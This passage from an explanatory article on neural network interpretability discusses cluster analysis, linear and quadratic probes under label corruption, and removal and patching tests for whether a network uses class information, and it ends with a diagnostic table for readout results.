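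The clusters depended strongly on how Nguyen and Kornblith had grouped the classes into categories for training. When they grouped the narrower classes at random, the clusters matched those classes much better. They suggest that the simplest way to recognise a category of unrelated things is to learn separate features for each, whereas members of a natural category share features.

High kNN accuracy doesn't guarantee clusters either. Earlier work had found that networks trained with the standard softmax loss gave the best linear and kNN results on new datasets, but Nguyen and Kornblith found that several other losses gave better clusters. Doimo's results for Image GPT showed a similar mismatch.

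A good cluster score doesn't mean that another training run would produce the same clusters. Clusters from separate training runs of the same network matched the true classes about equally well, but often grouped different images together. A claim about a particular cluster therefore needs support from several training runs.

### "The probe reveals what the network knows"

Sometimes a probe classifies better than the network it is attached to. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones and trained networks until they fitted nearly all the labels or reached 500 epochs. When some labels were still correct, accuracy on properly labelled test images rose early in training, then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels. Probes fitted to the hidden layers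 with the same corrupted labels often stayed much more accurate than the networks.

It is tempting to say that these networks know the right answers but don't give them. Whether that description fits depends on what the probe adds, so Ketha and Ramaswamy compared three:

- MASC represents each class by a set of perpendicular directions p₁, p₂, … that capture 99% of the class's variation, measured from the origin. It picks the class whose directions together lie at the smallest angle to the new point.
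- VeLPIC keeps only the main direction for each class, pointed towards the class mean, and picks the class with the largest projection.
- The third is ordinary logistic regression.

MASC's choice is the class with the highest value of

(h · p₁)² + (h · p₂)² + …

so it is a quadratic classifier. Part of its success could therefore come from its curved boundaries. VeLPIC is linear, and it resembles the cosine prototype rule. Its direction for a class is the leading eigenvector of S_c + μ_cμ_cᵀ, where S_c is the covariance within the class. When the class mean is long compared with the spread, this is close to the direction of the mean.

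VeLPIC beat MASC at many layers, especially with more corruption, so much of the hidden accuracy could be read out linearly. But MASC did much better at the two earliest layers measured in ResNet-18, which were also its best layers in that network. Logistic regression did worse than VeLPIC at most layers.

The result for logistic regression makes sense, because it tries to fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Class means are more robust. Suppose corruption replaces a share q of the labels with random ones from equally common classes. The examples labelled c then have a mean of

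(1 − q) μ_c + q μ̄

where μ̄ is the overall mean. With ten classes and q = 0.8, only 28% of the labels are right, but each class mean still lies in its original direction from μ̄, at a fifth of its original distance. If the true means are equally far from μ̄, the prototype boundaries don't move at all. The same reasoning applies roughly to VeLPIC. It assumes that a training image's representation doesn't depend on its wrong label, which becomes less true as the network memorises.

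The untrained networks provide the best evidence against attributing hidden knowledge to the trained ones. At the same two early layers of ResNet-18, with high corruption, MASC on the untrained network beat the best test accuracy the network itself reached at any point in training. The probe there learned the classes from features that random weights already provided. At lower corruption levels, the best layers of trained networks beat those of untrained ones for both MASC and VeLPIC, so training had made the classes easier to distinguish.

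### "Readable means used"

Ketha and Ramaswamy also show directly that a network's output weights can fail to make full use of information that the output layer could read. They replaced these weights with the VeLPIC directions for the last hidden layer and set the biases to zero, so that the network performed the same calculation as the probe and made the same predictions. In most of the memorising networks, test accuracy rose immediately.

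The gains often faded when training continued on the corrupted labels, though each of these tests used only one training run. For ResNet-18 with low corruption, the edit lowered accuracy because the last layer's probe was worse than the network. An edit like this shows what an output layer could use, but to find out what the network does use, we have to change the representation and keep the later weights fixed.

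A removal test does this in four steps:

1. Find the directions that carry the class information.
2. Remove them from each representation. For a single direction v of length 1, this means replacing h with h − (v · h)v.
3. Refit a probe to check that the information is gone.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure the change in the network's own accuracy.

Removing the probe's weight vector is often not enough. In the earlier example of stretched classes, the best linear rule relied almost entirely on the second activation. If we remove its weight direction, the class means still differ along the first activation, and a refitted probe scores Φ(0.97/3.00) ≈ 63%. Removing the direction between the class means makes the means equal, so a logistic probe has nothing to learn. *LEACE* also equalises them, while changing the representations as little as possible. A curved probe or kNN may still find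 the class, so the probes refitted in step 3 should include at least one of these.

A fall in accuracy after removing class directions can also come from general damage, so researchers compare it with the effect of removing other directions. In de Senneville and colleagues' study of images in prompts, removing 15 class directions did far more harm than removing 128 random ones. But 128 random directions out of 3,072 carry only about 4% of the squared activity on average, so a stricter control would remove directions that carry as much activity as the 15.

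If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. Patching a single direction is a useful complement because it puts in another class's value instead of deleting the original one. If h comes from class A and h′ from class B, we replace h with

h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

and leave everything else unchanged. If the network's answer changes to B, the later layers respond to this direction in the expected way. Patching in a value from another example of class A should leave the answer unchanged.

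Simple readouts can still be useful without an intervention. When choosing a layer for a new classifier, for example, only readability matters. Simple readouts can also show where class structure comes from. In all 16 of the particle-detector study's comparisons, the linear probe's F1 rose more from the most-common-class baseline to the untrained encoder than from the untrained encoder to the trained one. The architecture therefore contributed more than training did, and this finding doesn't depend on what any network does with the representations.

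### What to test next

In the table below, "high" means close to the best readout score on that layer or to the network's own score, and "low" means close to the score with shuffled labels. The patterns are meaningful only if all three readouts use the same examples and scaling. Whatever the pattern, showing that the network uses the class information also requires a removal or patching test.

| Probe | Prototypes | kNN | Likely geometry | Rival explanation | Next test |
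|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Well-separated class means, with neighbours mostly from the same class | The input was already this easy to classify, or test data leaked into fitting | Run the readouts on the raw input and with shuffled labels |
| High | High | Low | Different class means, but noise or hubs dominate the distances between points | Too few stored points, or a poor *k* | Correct for hubs, reduce the dimensions and add samples |
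| High | Low | High | Stretched classes, or several clusters per class that flat boundaries can still separate | A few activations with very large scales | Whiten; if prototypes still fail, fit several per class |
| High | Low | Low | A class difference along directions with little variance | The probe uses a shortcut, such as word identity | Whiten with shrinkage, and run a control task for the shortcut |
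| Low | High | High | Compact, roughly round classes | The probe has too few examples, too weak a penalty or many wrong labels | Add samples and strengthen the penalty |
| Low | High | Low | Different class means among many noisy activations | The probe overfits, and only averaging removes enough noise | Add samples, then try a more heavily penalised probe |
| Low | Low | High | Curved classes, or clusters that no flat boundary separates | Related inputs, such as frames of one video, are on both sides of the split | Keep related inputs together, then fit a nonlinear probe |
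| Low | Low | Low | No readable class, or one stored in a magnitude or combination of activations | The wrong token, or a mismatch between fitting and scoring examples | Check the token and the split, fit a quadratic probe, then patch the whole layer to see whether the answer depends on it |
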